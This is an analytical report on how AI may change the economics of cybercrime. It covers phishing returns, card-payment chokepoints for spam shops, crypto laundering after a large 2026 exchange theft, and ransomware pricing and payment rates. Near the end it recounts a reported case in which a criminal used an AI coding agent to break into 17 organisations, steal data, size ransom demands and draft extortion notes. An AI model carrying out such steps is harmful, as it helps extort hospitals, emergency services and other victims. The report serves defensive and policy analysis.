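Manheim describes systems as "secure by apathy" when they are safe only because nobody bothers to attack them. His examples include an unpatched email server, an internet-connected alarm clock and an ordinary person's Facebook account. These targets are worth less than an attack costs. If AI lowers that cost enough, many of them become worth attacking at about the same time, even though none has become less secure. A device that is worthless in itself can also give an attacker a way into other machines on the same home network.

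Manheim expects AI to help both attackers and defenders, but he thinks attackers will benefit first. He argues that even if automated attacks succeeded only a couple of percent of the time, there would be more break-ins than anyone could respond to. He also worries about scams, which can already be profitable with tiny success rates and could succeed much more often if scammers sent personalized messages in bulk.

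However, defenders can lower the conversion rate while AI lowers the cost. In the preprint's test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of 363 phishing or spam emails and raised no false alarms on 18 genuine ones. A filter that good would cut the average return on an AI email from $1.72 to just under five cents, less than the email cost to produce and send. But at the preprint's highest conversion rate, the email would still bring in about 16 cents and could make a small profit.

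Eighteen genuine emails are far too few to show that such a filter is safe to use. The true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%, and a company that lost even one genuine email in a hundred would soon complain. Claude also missed about a fifth of the ordinary phishing emails, though it caught all nine written by experts. Attackers could have an AI system redraft an email until it passed the filter, as Cutwail's customers did by hand.

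People can also become harder to fool. Americans received more of Storm's spam than anyone else and had the lowest response rate of any country, though better filters may explain part of that. According to the preprint, the large profits it calculates may last only until people and companies adapt. But tailored phishing may also leave security teams with fewer reports to learn from. Among the people in Francia and colleagues' study who did not choose to click, the share who would report the email fell from 37% to 28% as the messages became more personal, and more said they would just delete it. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the 7,700-person trial, recommends that organisations include personalised attacks in staff training and assume that some accounts will be compromised anyway.

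Defenders could also use AI to waste scammers' time by pretending to fall for their scams, as some volunteers already do by hand. In Herley's model, if fake replies cut the share of replies from real victims tenfold, the number of successful scams can fall by much more than tenfold. But this works only while answering replies takes up a lot of the scammer's time. If an AI system writes his replies too, a fake victim costs him very little.

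Email filters could cancel much of the advantage that AI gives to email attackers, but they don't protect an internet-connected alarm clock or someone who meets a scammer on a dating site. Manheim's argument is strongest for targets like these, which nobody is paid to defend.

The FBI's figures show the average loss growing faster than the number of victims, which suggests that attackers are not yet moving on to poorer targets. But people who lose $50 seldom report it, so the figures could miss a rise in small thefts. Much of the rise in reported losses comes from investment scams, which require weeks of conversation, so lowering the cost of conversation could matter more than lowering the cost of email.

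## Payment systems as a chokepoint

A spammer who persuades someone to buy still has to collect the money. Thousands of companies could host his website, and millions of infected computers could send his mail. But in 2010 almost all his customers paid by Visa or Mastercard, and few banks would accept card payments for a shop selling unlicensed pills. An account at one of those banks was therefore a chokepoint, a resource that many offenders depend on and cannot quickly replace.

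### Following spam to the bank

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the route from spam email to delivery of the goods. Over three months in 2010 they collected almost a billion web addresses from spam and sent automated browsers to the sites. They kept the sites that sold medicines, imitation luxury goods or pirated software, and sorted them into 45 affiliate programmes and shop brands. Then they tried to place 120 orders, using a new prepaid Visa card for each. Banks authorised 76 of the orders, and the company that issued the cards told the researchers which bank had asked for the money.

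In one case, the Grum botnet sent an advertisement for Viagra that led to a shop called Pharmacy Express. The shop's web address came from a Russian registrar. The server that looked up the address was in China, the website in Brazil and the payment page in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and ten days later a packet of pills arrived from Chennai.

Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts, handled payment for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. That figure is a share of spam rather than sales, so a programme that advertised heavily counts for more than one that sold well. The researchers also had to assume that all of a programme's shops used the same bank, though they found only two exceptions among the orders they placed.

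A concentrated market is a chokepoint only if customers can't easily switch suppliers. A single registrar had sold almost 40% of the advertised domain names, but spammers could easily have used another. The researchers kept placing orders for the next four months, which gave better evidence that banks were scarce. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but only one bank appeared that the researchers had not already seen.

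### Why banks drop merchants

A card payment involves five parties, as McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, explain:

1. The cardholder gives the card number to the merchant.
2. The merchant sends the number and the price to its own bank, called the acquiring bank.
3. The acquiring bank passes the request through the card association, such as Visa.
4. The issuing bank, which gave the customer the card, approves or refuses the payment.
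5. About a day later, the issuing bank transfers the money to the acquiring bank.

Customers can dispute a charge many months later, and if the merchant has disappeared by then, the acquiring bank has to refund them. Banks therefore treat some kinds of shop, including online pharmacies, as high-risk. They may charge such a shop 10% or more of each sale, compared with under 2% for an ordinary retailer, and they commonly hold back another 10% of its revenue for 90 to 180 days. A programme with sales of $1 million a month would have $300,000 to $600,000 held back, and could lose all of it if someone complained that the business was illegal.

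The table compares the cost of replacing a merchant account with the cost of replacing other things a spam-advertised shop needs, using figures from the two studies.

| Resource | Alternatives | Time and cost to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Web hosting | Thousands of companies and millions of infected computers | Available on demand, from about $30 a month |
| Domain name | About 900 accredited registrars | Minutes and a few dollars |
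| Merchant account | A small number of willing banks | Often weeks, and possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars in withheld revenue |

Visa and Mastercard forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. A company whose brand is being counterfeited can use this rule against the shop selling the counterfeits without needing a judge or the cooperation of the Russian police. It can buy something from the shop, find out which account received the money and complain to the card association, which then tells the acquiring bank to act. A bank that does nothing faces rising fines and can eventually lose the right to offer merchant accounts.

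In June 2011, Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk, raised its fines and required banks to have $100 million in equity before they signed up new high-risk merchants. Krebs on Security (2012) quotes a pharmacy programme's manager, who told a Russian forum that fines of $25,000 for each domain selling brands such as Viagra began in November 2011. At around $100 an order, one fine equals the revenue from 250 sales, which would take about 3 billion messages at Storm's conversion rate.

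### Why software sellers collapsed and pharmacies survived

McCoy and colleagues placed test orders with 40 affiliate programmes over two years, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling counterfeit software. Of 676 attempted orders, 429 succeeded, and 30 banks processed the payments. The researchers also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints by brand owners against merchant accounts. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

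Accounts also close for other reasons, so accounts that drew a complaint should be compared with accounts that did not. The table shows what happened to the researchers' next orders after an account went out of use. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Next order | Pharmacy, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacy, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
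|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Paid through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

A pharmacy that drew a complaint usually lost its bank but stayed in business. Software sellers did much worse. One large manufacturer targeted every programme that sold counterfeit software, and each new account those programmes opened. In late November 2011 one programme told its affiliates that its bank had "stopped working". Someone on a Russian forum soon reported that all the software programmes had closed, but two had kept their banks by dropping the manufacturer's products. This worked because only a brand's owner can complain about sales of that brand.

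The 38% in the table represents only six accounts. A Latvian bank that several software sellers used failed in the same month, for unrelated reasons. Some shops may also have refused the researchers' orders because they suspected a test. But the bank failure can't explain why the sellers struggled to find another bank, and the sellers' own announcements support the researchers' account. The campaign closed down most of this trade, at least for a time.

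Pharmacies were harder to eliminate because there were more of them, they made more money and the complaints against them were less thorough, but they still suffered. Stefan Savage, who worked on both studies, wrote in a comment on the Krebs article that pharmacy programmes kept only 10–20% of their sales as profit. For a programme that kept 15%, forfeiting a tenth of six months' revenue would wipe out four months' profit. Savage said two of the programmes in the study, RxCashCow and CashAdmin, had basically shut down by October 2012.

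### How merchants fought back

The pharmacies tried to keep out undercover buyers, but each method also put off real customers. Some telephoned new customers to check their orders, and others asked for a copy of a driving licence or a prescription. One affiliate complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through after his programme started asking for photo ID. Some programmes served only existing customers, which kept out new investigators but lost the programmes most of their sales. Others sold generic medicines under unfamiliar names to give brand owners less to complain about.

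Programmes also lied to the banks about their type of business. In 2010 almost 90% of the pharmacy payments carried the correct business code. By the last two months of the study, nearly 70% carried a wrong one, such as the code for a grocery shop. One programme selling software took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Many banks ended such arrangements as soon as they found out.

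Programmes that lost card processing tried PayPal, Western Union, cash on delivery and Bitcoin. Savage wrote that sales fell by an order of magnitude, because American customers would not use unfamiliar payment methods.

Merchants later found more durable ways around the banks. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes companies that specialised in processing card payments for counterfeiters and shared blacklists of suspected test buyers. Card enforcement could therefore make these businesses much less profitable, but only while brand owners kept making test purchases and complaining.

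### How cryptocurrency loosened the restraint

Savage expected ransomware to be an exception. Someone shopping for pills will go to another shop if the payment method is strange, but a frightened victim may be willing to buy a prepaid voucher or learn to use Bitcoin. Cards were also of little use to extortionists, because the victim could dispute the charge after getting the files back.

Criminals extorted money online before Bitcoin existed, but cryptocurrency let them collect payments that no bank had to approve or could reverse. It also made it practical to demand very large sums from organisations. A victim could pay CryptoLocker's $400 in vouchers, but a company could hardly pay $1 million with 10,000 vouchers of $100 each.

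Criminals still have to turn the cryptocurrency into money they can spend, which creates new chokepoints. One is the exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money and can freeze a customer's account. Another is the issuer of a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The issuer can freeze its coins wherever they are held. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so nobody can freeze them in this way.

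The theft of $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, the largest heist in history, tested these controls. The United States blames North Korean hackers, and North Korea denies it. AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026) reports that issuers froze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Another $2.4 billion or so, in bitcoin and ether, may have been impossible for any issuer to freeze, according to an estimate in IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* (2026).

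The FBI published the thieves' cryptocurrency addresses and asked services to block them. THORChain, a service for swapping one cryptocurrency for another, says it does not censor transactions. More than $600 million of the stolen funds has passed through it, though this figure may count some money twice. Another $342 million went through a service that combines many people's coins in one transaction to hide where they came from. The launderers will still need someone, such as a private broker, to give them cash.

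North Korea may already have been paid. Greig (2026), *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, quotes Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, as saying that the group immediately hands stolen funds to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, so the launderers bear the risk of later freezes. Freezes should still hurt the hackers indirectly, because launderers who expect to lose half the money will pay less for it. But the $3.45 billion that issuers did not freeze is more than twice the $1.4 billion that the same group stole from the exchange Bybit in 2025, so a freeze of 45% leaves the hackers ample reason to steal again.

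### Launderers and money mules

Most offenders can't launder large sums by themselves, so they hire specialists. The research firm Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020. The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto* reports that Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of the 2025 total, or about $44 million a day. The increase is more certain than the amounts. A Senate Banking Committee document cites a TRM Labs estimate of more than $100 billion for the Chinese networks alone.

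Some of these networks use money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. Asia Times describes launderers who use large numbers of mules to access mainstream exchanges. When an exchange checks a customer's identity, it may therefore be checking a real person who has lent or sold the account. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, found that accounts at Coinbase, a large American exchange, sent more than $700,000 to an address the US Treasury had linked to a drug cartel's launderer.

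Stricter exchanges seem to have pushed some of the money elsewhere. The news site Unchained reports that criminal funds flowing to the Chinese networks have grown 7,325 times faster since 2020 than those flowing to exchanges. That ratio exaggerates the shift because the networks started from almost nothing, but it is consistent with displacement, in which offenders move to another method or supplier after one is closed.

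The launderers also depend on a chokepoint, the "guarantee" marketplaces that hold the payment until the work is done. They use these marketplaces because they and their customers can't sue each other. In September 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on one of the largest, Xinbi Guarantee, and obtained a warrant to seize its channels on the messaging service Telegram. It also seized $52.8 million from 52 of the marketplace's wallets (Reddick, 2026, *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*). Xinbi had processed at least $24 billion since 2022, so the seizure amounted to about 0.2% of its past business. Losing a trusted intermediary could do more damage than losing the money, but only if customers can't quickly move to another marketplace.

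### What AI changes

AI can forge the documents and faces that banks ask for when someone opens an account. In November 2024 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, warned that criminals had opened bank accounts with identities they appeared to have made with AI, and had used the accounts to receive and launder stolen money. AI can also recruit money mules by message, tell them what to do and keep track of hundreds of accounts. If identity checks were the only barrier, cheap forgeries would remove most of the restraint that payment systems place on crime.

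The money that banks hold back from card sales is another barrier. If AI let a pharmacy programme open merchant accounts as easily as it buys domain names, but a complaint closed each account after a month, the programme would lose the 10% of sales held back each time. With profits of only 10–20% of sales, it would lose at least half its profit, even before fines. Banks could also hold back more from new merchants if forged applications became common. A fraudster who delivers nothing has a much bigger margin and could afford to lose 10%, though his victims would dispute the charges.

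This defence doesn't exist for cryptocurrency, where the recipient gets the full payment at once, so defenders have to freeze the money before it moves on. After the Binance theft, the launderers made about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets, moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the tracing firm Elliptic, thinks this was ordinary automation with human oversight rather than an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps of a task by itself. If he is right, the launderers didn't need AI to move faster than a person could follow. An agent could be more useful for finding new routes when a service blocks the old ones. But defenders can automate too, and the Secret Service says it began freezing funds within minutes.

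AI could also help the people who make test purchases. Counterfeiters screen their customers by asking for documents and looking for repeated names, addresses and phone numbers. With AI, an investigator could maintain convincing identities for many more fake customers, if the law allowed it.

The greater danger to the old chokepoint may come from AI agents that make legitimate purchases. In April 2025 Visa and Mastercard both announced systems that let a customer's AI agent pay by card. Those payments still go to a merchant with a bank, so brand owners can complain about them as before. But in May 2025 Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol that lets software pay in stablecoins. Pill sellers failed with Bitcoin largely because their customers found it unfamiliar, and an agent could remove that difficulty by handling the payment. The evidence reviewed here does not show that counterfeiters have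 benefited yet. If they do, stablecoin issuers will have to do some of the policing that banks and card associations do now.

Even if AI becomes very good at opening accounts and moving funds, criminals will still need someone to accept their money and let them spend it. Exchanges, issuers and banks can refuse, so this restraint should remain more effective against sellers and fraudsters than against extortionists, whose victims will pay in whatever form they demand. It does not stop attackers who only want to cause damage, because there is no payment to freeze.

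## Ransomware: prices, trust and refusal to pay

Ransomware is the hardest historical case to reconcile with the prediction that AI misuse will settle at a manageable level. Spam had been contained for years when ransomware payments roughly quadrupled in 2020. The extortionists used the same kinds of suppliers as the spammers, but they had found victims who would pay hundreds of thousands of dollars rather than a hundred dollars. Total payments have since stopped growing, but the number of organisations that criminals say they have attacked has reached new records.

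### Who does what in an attack

In ransomware-as-a-service, the developers who run the brand share each ransom with the affiliates who carry out the attacks. LockBit, for years one of the most active groups, took about 20% and left the rest to the affiliate. The developers also run the website that publishes the files of victims who refuse to pay. The affiliate or a specialist negotiator bargains with the victim, usually through a chat page on a hidden website.

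Victims hire negotiators too. One of these firms, Coveware, publishes quarterly figures from its own cases.

Affiliates now pay brokers little for access to a victim's network. The average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to an estimate cited in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) reports that brokers took in at least $14 million in 2025, less than two cents for every dollar of ransom. Affiliates probably spend much more on the skilled work that follows, and they earn nothing from it if the victim refuses to pay.

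### How criminals set the price

A company that has lost its files can compare the ransom with what the key would save. Paying makes financial sense if:

ransom < chance that the key works × (cost of recovery without the key − cost of recovery with it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's recovery would cost $3 million without the key and $1 million with it, and that the key has a 90% chance of working. The key is then worth up to $1.8 million to the company, which is 90% of the $2 million it could save. If good backups cut the cost of recovering without the key to $1.2 million, the key is worth no more than $180,000. Backups can therefore lower the ransom even when the victim pays.

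Criminals have to guess what the decryption key is worth to a victim, even if they look up its revenue and search the stolen files for bank balances and insurance policies. Suppose that nine victims out of ten would pay at most $100,000 and the tenth would pay $2 million. A group that demands $100,000 from all ten collects $1 million, while a group that demands $2 million from all ten and refuses to bargain collects $2 million from a single victim. So a low payment rate can result from the criminals' own pricing as well as from resistance by victims.

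Real groups use both approaches. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes the Akira group, which attacks large numbers of mid-sized companies, generally demands less and gets paid more often than average. Other groups put far more effort into each victim. The Silent Ransom group targets law firms and has sent people posing as IT staff into their offices to copy files, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026).

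### What victims have paid

Chainalysis estimates total ransomware payments by adding up the money sent to cryptocurrency addresses it has linked to ransomware groups. Its estimates for past years rise as it finds more addresses. The table compares its latest estimates for 2020 to 2025, listed in ETHNews' *Ransomware Payments Drop to $820M in 2025 Despite Record Attacks* (2026), with earlier ones. The earlier estimates come from The Record, Koven's Senate testimony on Chainalysis's behalf (2022), Schneier's *Ransomware Payments Are Down*, and CPO Magazine's *Chainalysis: Global Ransomware Payments Top $1 Billion*, which also gives the 2019 total.

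| Year | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | $220 million (published in 2024) |
| 2020 | $694 million | $997 million |
| 2021 | $602 million | $1,086 million |
| 2022 | $457 million | $637 million |
| 2023 | $1,100 million | $1,230 million |
| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million |
| 2025 | – | $820 million |

Chainalysis has raised its estimate of 2021 ransomware payments by 80% since first publishing it, so small year-to-year changes mean little. Payments appear to have fallen by 8% in 2025, but Chainalysis expects that year's total to reach $900 million or more, which would erase the decline.

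The larger drop in 2024 is more certain because it also appears in reports from American banks. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) found that reported payments fell by a third, from about $1.1 billion in 2023 to $734 million in 2024. These figures include some attempted payments and miss anything that banks did not report, but they don't depend on Chainalysis's list of addresses.

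Ransomware payments jumped in 2020 and have since stayed between about $640 million and $1.23 billion a year, with no upward trend. This is good evidence that ransomware revenue can level off without anyone eliminating the crime. It is weaker evidence about the damage, because ransoms are only a small part of the cost. Chainalysis puts the economic damage from the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at about $2.5 billion, three times all the ransoms it traced that year. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of victims by a security company, the average cost of recovery was $1.7 million, up 11% in a year.

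In Coveware's cases, the share of ransomware victims who paid fell from around 85% in 2019 (Briefly, *No one pays ransomware demands anymore*) to 28% in early 2024 (IAPP, *Report shows decreased ransomware payments*, 2024) and 23% in the third quarter of 2025 (SecurityWeek, *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*). It reached a new low in the second quarter of 2026, then rose slightly to just over 20% in the third (Coveware, *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails*, 2026).

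The amounts that Coveware's clients paid have been much less steady.

| Quarter | Median payment | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $140,000 | $377,000 |
| Q4 2025 | $325,000 | $592,000 |
| Q1 2026 | $300,750 | $680,000 |
| Q2 2026 | $150,000 | $1,881,000 |
| Q3 2026 | $400,000 | $1,025,000 |

A few large settlements can greatly change the average payment. In the second quarter of 2026 the average almost tripled, largely because of payments by law firms, while the median halved. Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) attributed the previous quarter's small fall in the median to better backups and firmer refusals to pay among smaller companies, but the median has since risen above its earlier level. Chainalysis's median for 2025 was only about $60,000, probably because small victims rarely hire a negotiating firm like Coveware.

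### More attacks, fewer payers

Ransomware revenue equals the number of attacks times the share of victims who pay times the average payment, so it can fall even as attacks rise. In 2025 criminals claimed to have hit 50% more victims than the year before, but total payments fell 8%, so revenue per claimed victim fell about 39%. If the 2025 total eventually reaches $900 million, the fall will be about 33%.

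Claimed attacks have kept rising. Ransomware groups listed 2,830 victims on their websites in the third quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter, according to Check Point figures in Pogorelec (2026), *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*. The security company GuidePoint counted 2,760. The research site Comparitech counted 2,627, according to Coker (2026), *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*.

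However, these lists exaggerate the growth in attacks when fewer victims pay, because groups mostly list victims who have refused or are still negotiating. If criminals attack 1,000 organisations and half of them pay, about 500 appear on the websites. If only a quarter pay, about 750 appear, a 50% rise with no increase in attacks. Some groups also repost old victims or copy names from competitors' lists. American banks' reports, which don't rely on the criminals' websites, show much slower growth, from 1,403 incidents in 2021 to 1,476 in 2024. But banks mostly hear about victims who pay, so their reports probably understate the growth.

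Payment rates also depend on who counts as a victim. Chainalysis's payment rate fell from 79% in 2022 to 64% in 2024 and 29% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The 2025 drop may shrink as Chainalysis finds more of that year's payments. Sophos, by contrast, found that 48% of victims paid, close to its four-year average.

The surveys conflict less than they seem to, because Sophos's 48% covers only victims whose data the attackers encrypted. Encryption succeeded in 56% of the attacks, so about 27% of all victims in the survey paid after losing access to their data, which is close to the rates from Coveware and Chainalysis. This also suggests that part of the long fall in Coveware's rate comes from a change in the attacks, since more of them now involve only stolen data and victims pay less often in those cases. Companies that can't open their files may be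 almost as willing to pay as they were four years ago.

### Why more victims refuse

Backups are the simplest explanation for victims' refusal to pay, because a company that can restore its own files has little use for a decryption key. The incident response firm Arete told Chainalysis that fewer victims were paying because they had better backups and could stop attackers earlier. But backups don't prevent criminals from publishing stolen data, which is one reason criminals began threatening to do so.

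Insurance can make ransom payments more or less likely. Insurers can require backups and stronger login checks before they sell a policy, but a policy that reimburses ransoms makes paying cheaper for the victim. CPO Magazine reports that insurers had become much stricter about payments by 2022. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports that the share of GuidePoint clients who paid fell from 50% to 21% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Many of GuidePoint's clients have cyber insurance, which suggests that insured companies can refuse too, though the 21% represents only six of 29 cases.

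Sanctions make some payments illegal, and a victim often can't tell who will receive the money. The Record's *Ransomware payments doubled to more than $1 billion in 2023* says observers linked the low total for 2022 to the war in Ukraine and the fear of breaking sanctions. Payments nearly doubled the following year, so sanctions alone did not have a lasting effect. The evidence that police action had one is somewhat stronger, because payments fell in 2024 straight after police disrupted ALPHV and LockBit, the two groups that took the most money in FinCEN's data, and have not recovered.

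Broken promises matter most when criminals have stolen data without locking the victim's files. A victim whose files are locked can ask the criminals to unlock a sample before it pays, but criminals can't prove that they have deleted every copy of a stolen file. When police took over LockBit's servers, they found data that the group had promised to delete. In June 2026, criminals stole customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a second group then turned out to have samples. Later that year, leaked chat logs from Silent Ransom identified several victims who had paid to keep their incidents secret.

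Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributed, but distrust of promises explains why Coveware's clients paid in only 15% of cases involving data theft alone in the second quarter of 2026.

### CL0P's five mass thefts

CL0P's attacks provide the clearest record of how victims' behaviour changed, because the group used the same method five times. It buys an exploit for a flaw in widely used business software that the maker doesn't yet know about, and steals data from as many of the software's users as it can before anyone notices. It then demands money from each of them, without encrypting anything. The table gives the results from Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026).

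| Software and year | Organisations affected | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | Close to 20% |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None of Coveware's cases |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | Hundreds | Among the lowest of any CL0P campaign |

The MOVEit campaign earned CL0P more than $100 million despite a low payment rate, according to CPO Magazine. If 2.5% of victims paid, that was 50 to 75 organisations, paying an average of at least $1.3 million each. Coveware thinks the Accellion campaign, with ten times the payment rate, earned tens of millions of dollars.

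The Oracle campaign is better evidence than the MOVEit and Cleo campaigns that victims had become less willing to pay. Many MOVEit victims could work out what CL0P had taken, and the Cleo data was not very sensitive, so those victims had other reasons not to pay. Oracle's customers generally couldn't tell what CL0P had stolen, and the software often held sensitive commercial records. Coveware says these conditions would have led many victims to pay in 2021. By 2025 companies had learned that payment would not remove their legal duty to report the theft, protect them from lawsuits or stop the criminals from keeping the data.

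These rates come from Coveware's own cases and estimates, and companies that pay quietly may never contact a firm like Coveware. Still, the decline is too large to explain easily by changes in which companies sought help.

Refusal to pay may also push criminals towards more harmful attacks. Coveware expects some groups to return to encrypting files, because victims are more likely to pay when they can't operate. Encrypting a hospital's files can stop it from treating patients, which is worse for society than the embarrassment to the hospital and the exposure of its patients that theft causes.

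### How police damaged trust in LockBit

In February 2024, police from several countries, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, took over LockBit's website and servers. They left messages on LockBit's system for affiliates who logged in, and in May they named the man they believed was LockBit's leader. Affiliates who had relied on LockBit to protect their identities now had to assume the police had its records.

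The agency had identified 194 affiliates who used LockBit up to February, and it found that up to 114 of them had probably never earned a ransom. By May it counted only 69 affiliates, a fall of 64%. This drop is an indirect measure of trust, since some affiliates may have left because they feared arrest or because the system had stopped working. Affiliates of other groups soon had reason for suspicion too. In March 2024 the leaders of ALPHV closed the group and apparently kept a $22 million ransom, part of which they owed to an affiliate.

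LockBit came back but did not regain its former position. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) found that LockBit listed 163 victims in that quarter, up from 79 in the previous quarter. The number then fell in each of the next two quarters, and LockBit dropped out of the ten most active groups. Researchers cited by Pogorelec suggest that affiliates had found new partners and declined to return.

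The affiliates who left LockBit could still work elsewhere. In the third quarter of 2026, 117 ransomware brands listed at least one victim, and the ten largest accounted for 49% of victims, down from 71% at the start of the year. This fragmentation may discourage payment, because a group that appeared last month has no record to help victims decide whether to trust it.

### Do ransomware groups hold back?

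Extortionists have two reasons to limit the damage they do. A bankrupt victim can't pay, and an attack that alarms a government may lead it to use police and intelligence agencies against them. If these reasons were strong enough, criminals would help keep ransomware endemic.

The best-known test is the May 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The attackers used software from a group called DarkSide. The company shut its pipeline for several days, and drivers queued for petrol. Colonial paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. DarkSide declared that its goal was "to make money, and not creating problems for society", and promised to check its affiliates' targets in future. Within days it said it had lost control of its servers and was closing. Two large Russian-language crime forums banned advertisements for ransomware.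 In June the US Justice Department recovered most of the bitcoin.

DarkSide regretted the attention only after the attack, and its people do not seem to have retired. The FBI later linked many of the developers and money launderers behind ALPHV to DarkSide. ALPHV took about $395 million between 2022 and 2024, more than any other group in FinCEN's data.

Attacks on hospitals are stronger evidence against restraint. In the same month as the Colonial attack, the Conti group disabled the computers of Ireland's national health service. It handed over the decryption key for free but kept threatening to publish patients' data. ALPHV at first told its affiliates not to attack hospitals. After the FBI disrupted the group in December 2023, its administrator encouraged them to attack hospitals, and US agencies reported that healthcare became its most common target. The attack on the payment processor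 Change Healthcare followed within three months. Police pressure had removed ALPHV's reason for restraint, because the group was already being pursued and had less to lose.

Attacks on healthcare like ALPHV's are common. FinCEN counted 389 incidents in the sector between 2022 and 2024, and about $305 million in payments. Healthcare organisations made up 14% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, and Comparitech found a significant increase in attacks on them in the third quarter.

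Criminal restraint is therefore weak protection, and it probably becomes weaker as the ransomware market fragments. A large brand that provokes a government can lose its whole business, but an affiliate who can switch to another brand within a week has much less to lose.

### AI in extortion

In an August 2025 threat intelligence report, Anthropic described a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to extort at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent looked for vulnerable networks, collected passwords and helped choose which files to steal. It also read victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the data rather than encrypting it. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not report how much, if anything, the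 victims paid.

One person did work that would normally need several specialists. The case shows that AI models much weaker than today's could carry out this kind of extortion in 2025, but not whether it was profitable.

Two surveys in 2026 appear to show that AI is now part of most ransomware attacks. One is the *2026 Ransomware Risk Report*, part of an annual series from the security company Semperis, which CBS News covered in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. In the survey, 84% of victims said that attackers had used AI against them. Like the FBI's count of AI-related complaints, this figure depends on what victims noticed or assumed. Some of the same victims were among the 44% who said that attackers had exploited the victims' own AI systems.

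Proofpoint, an email security company, ran the other survey. In *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, Palmer (2026) reports that 65% of organisations hit by ransomware said AI made the attack more effective, for instance by producing more convincing phishing emails. Both survey companies sell protection against such attacks. Proofpoint's chief strategy officer said AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware", though he thinks it has improved the attacks that lead to ransomware.

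The surveys count any use of AI, however minor, so "linked to AI" does not mean that AI ran the attack or that the attack would have failed without it. Still, the share of attacks involving AI is probably much closer to the surveys' figures than to the share suggested by the FBI's handful of complaints, since drafting an email or a script is now an obvious use for AI.

The available totals don't show that AI has increased ransom payments. Payments were roughly flat in 2025, and there is no full-year total for 2026. Sophos found higher recovery costs but didn't attribute the rise to AI.

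AI could still weaken the restraints on price and effort. In the earlier example, a group that could identify its one rich victim could demand $2 million from that victim and $100,000 from each of the other nine. All ten would pay, and the group would collect $2.9 million instead of $2 million. Reading thousands of stolen documents to find out what a victim can afford used to take too long for most attacks, but Claude did this for the criminal in Anthropic's case.

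Cheaper labour also lets criminals make a profit when more victims refuse to pay. Suppose an affiliate keeps 80% of a $60,000 ransom, pays $439 for access and spends $5,000 (an invented figure) on labour for each attack. The affiliate breaks even if 11% of victims pay. If AI cut the labour cost to $500, 2% would be enough, which is below Coveware's estimate for MOVEit. Refusals could then keep revenue down without reducing the number of attacks, and each victim would still have to pay for the cleanup.

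A lone criminal with an AI agent also has no affiliates for the police to turn against him. Coveware already counts such independent attackers separately, and they accounted for 17% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026 and 6% in the third. But a lone criminal also lacks a reputation, and AI doesn't make his promise to delete stolen data more believable. Victims' refusal to pay should therefore remain a stronger restraint on data theft than on attacks that stop an organisation from working.

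## Takedowns, account bans and model safeguards

When police or companies seize criminal servers, the harm usually falls for a few weeks or months and then returns. The simplest model of an epidemic helps explain why it returns and what would keep it down.

### Why the harm comes back

Suppose that each infected computer would infect b others a week if all the rest were clean, and that owners clean a share g of the infected computers each week. Call the infected share of all computers i. Some attempts are wasted on machines that already have the infection, so new infections add b × i × (1 − i) a week, while cleaning removes g × i. The two balance when

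i = 1 − g/b

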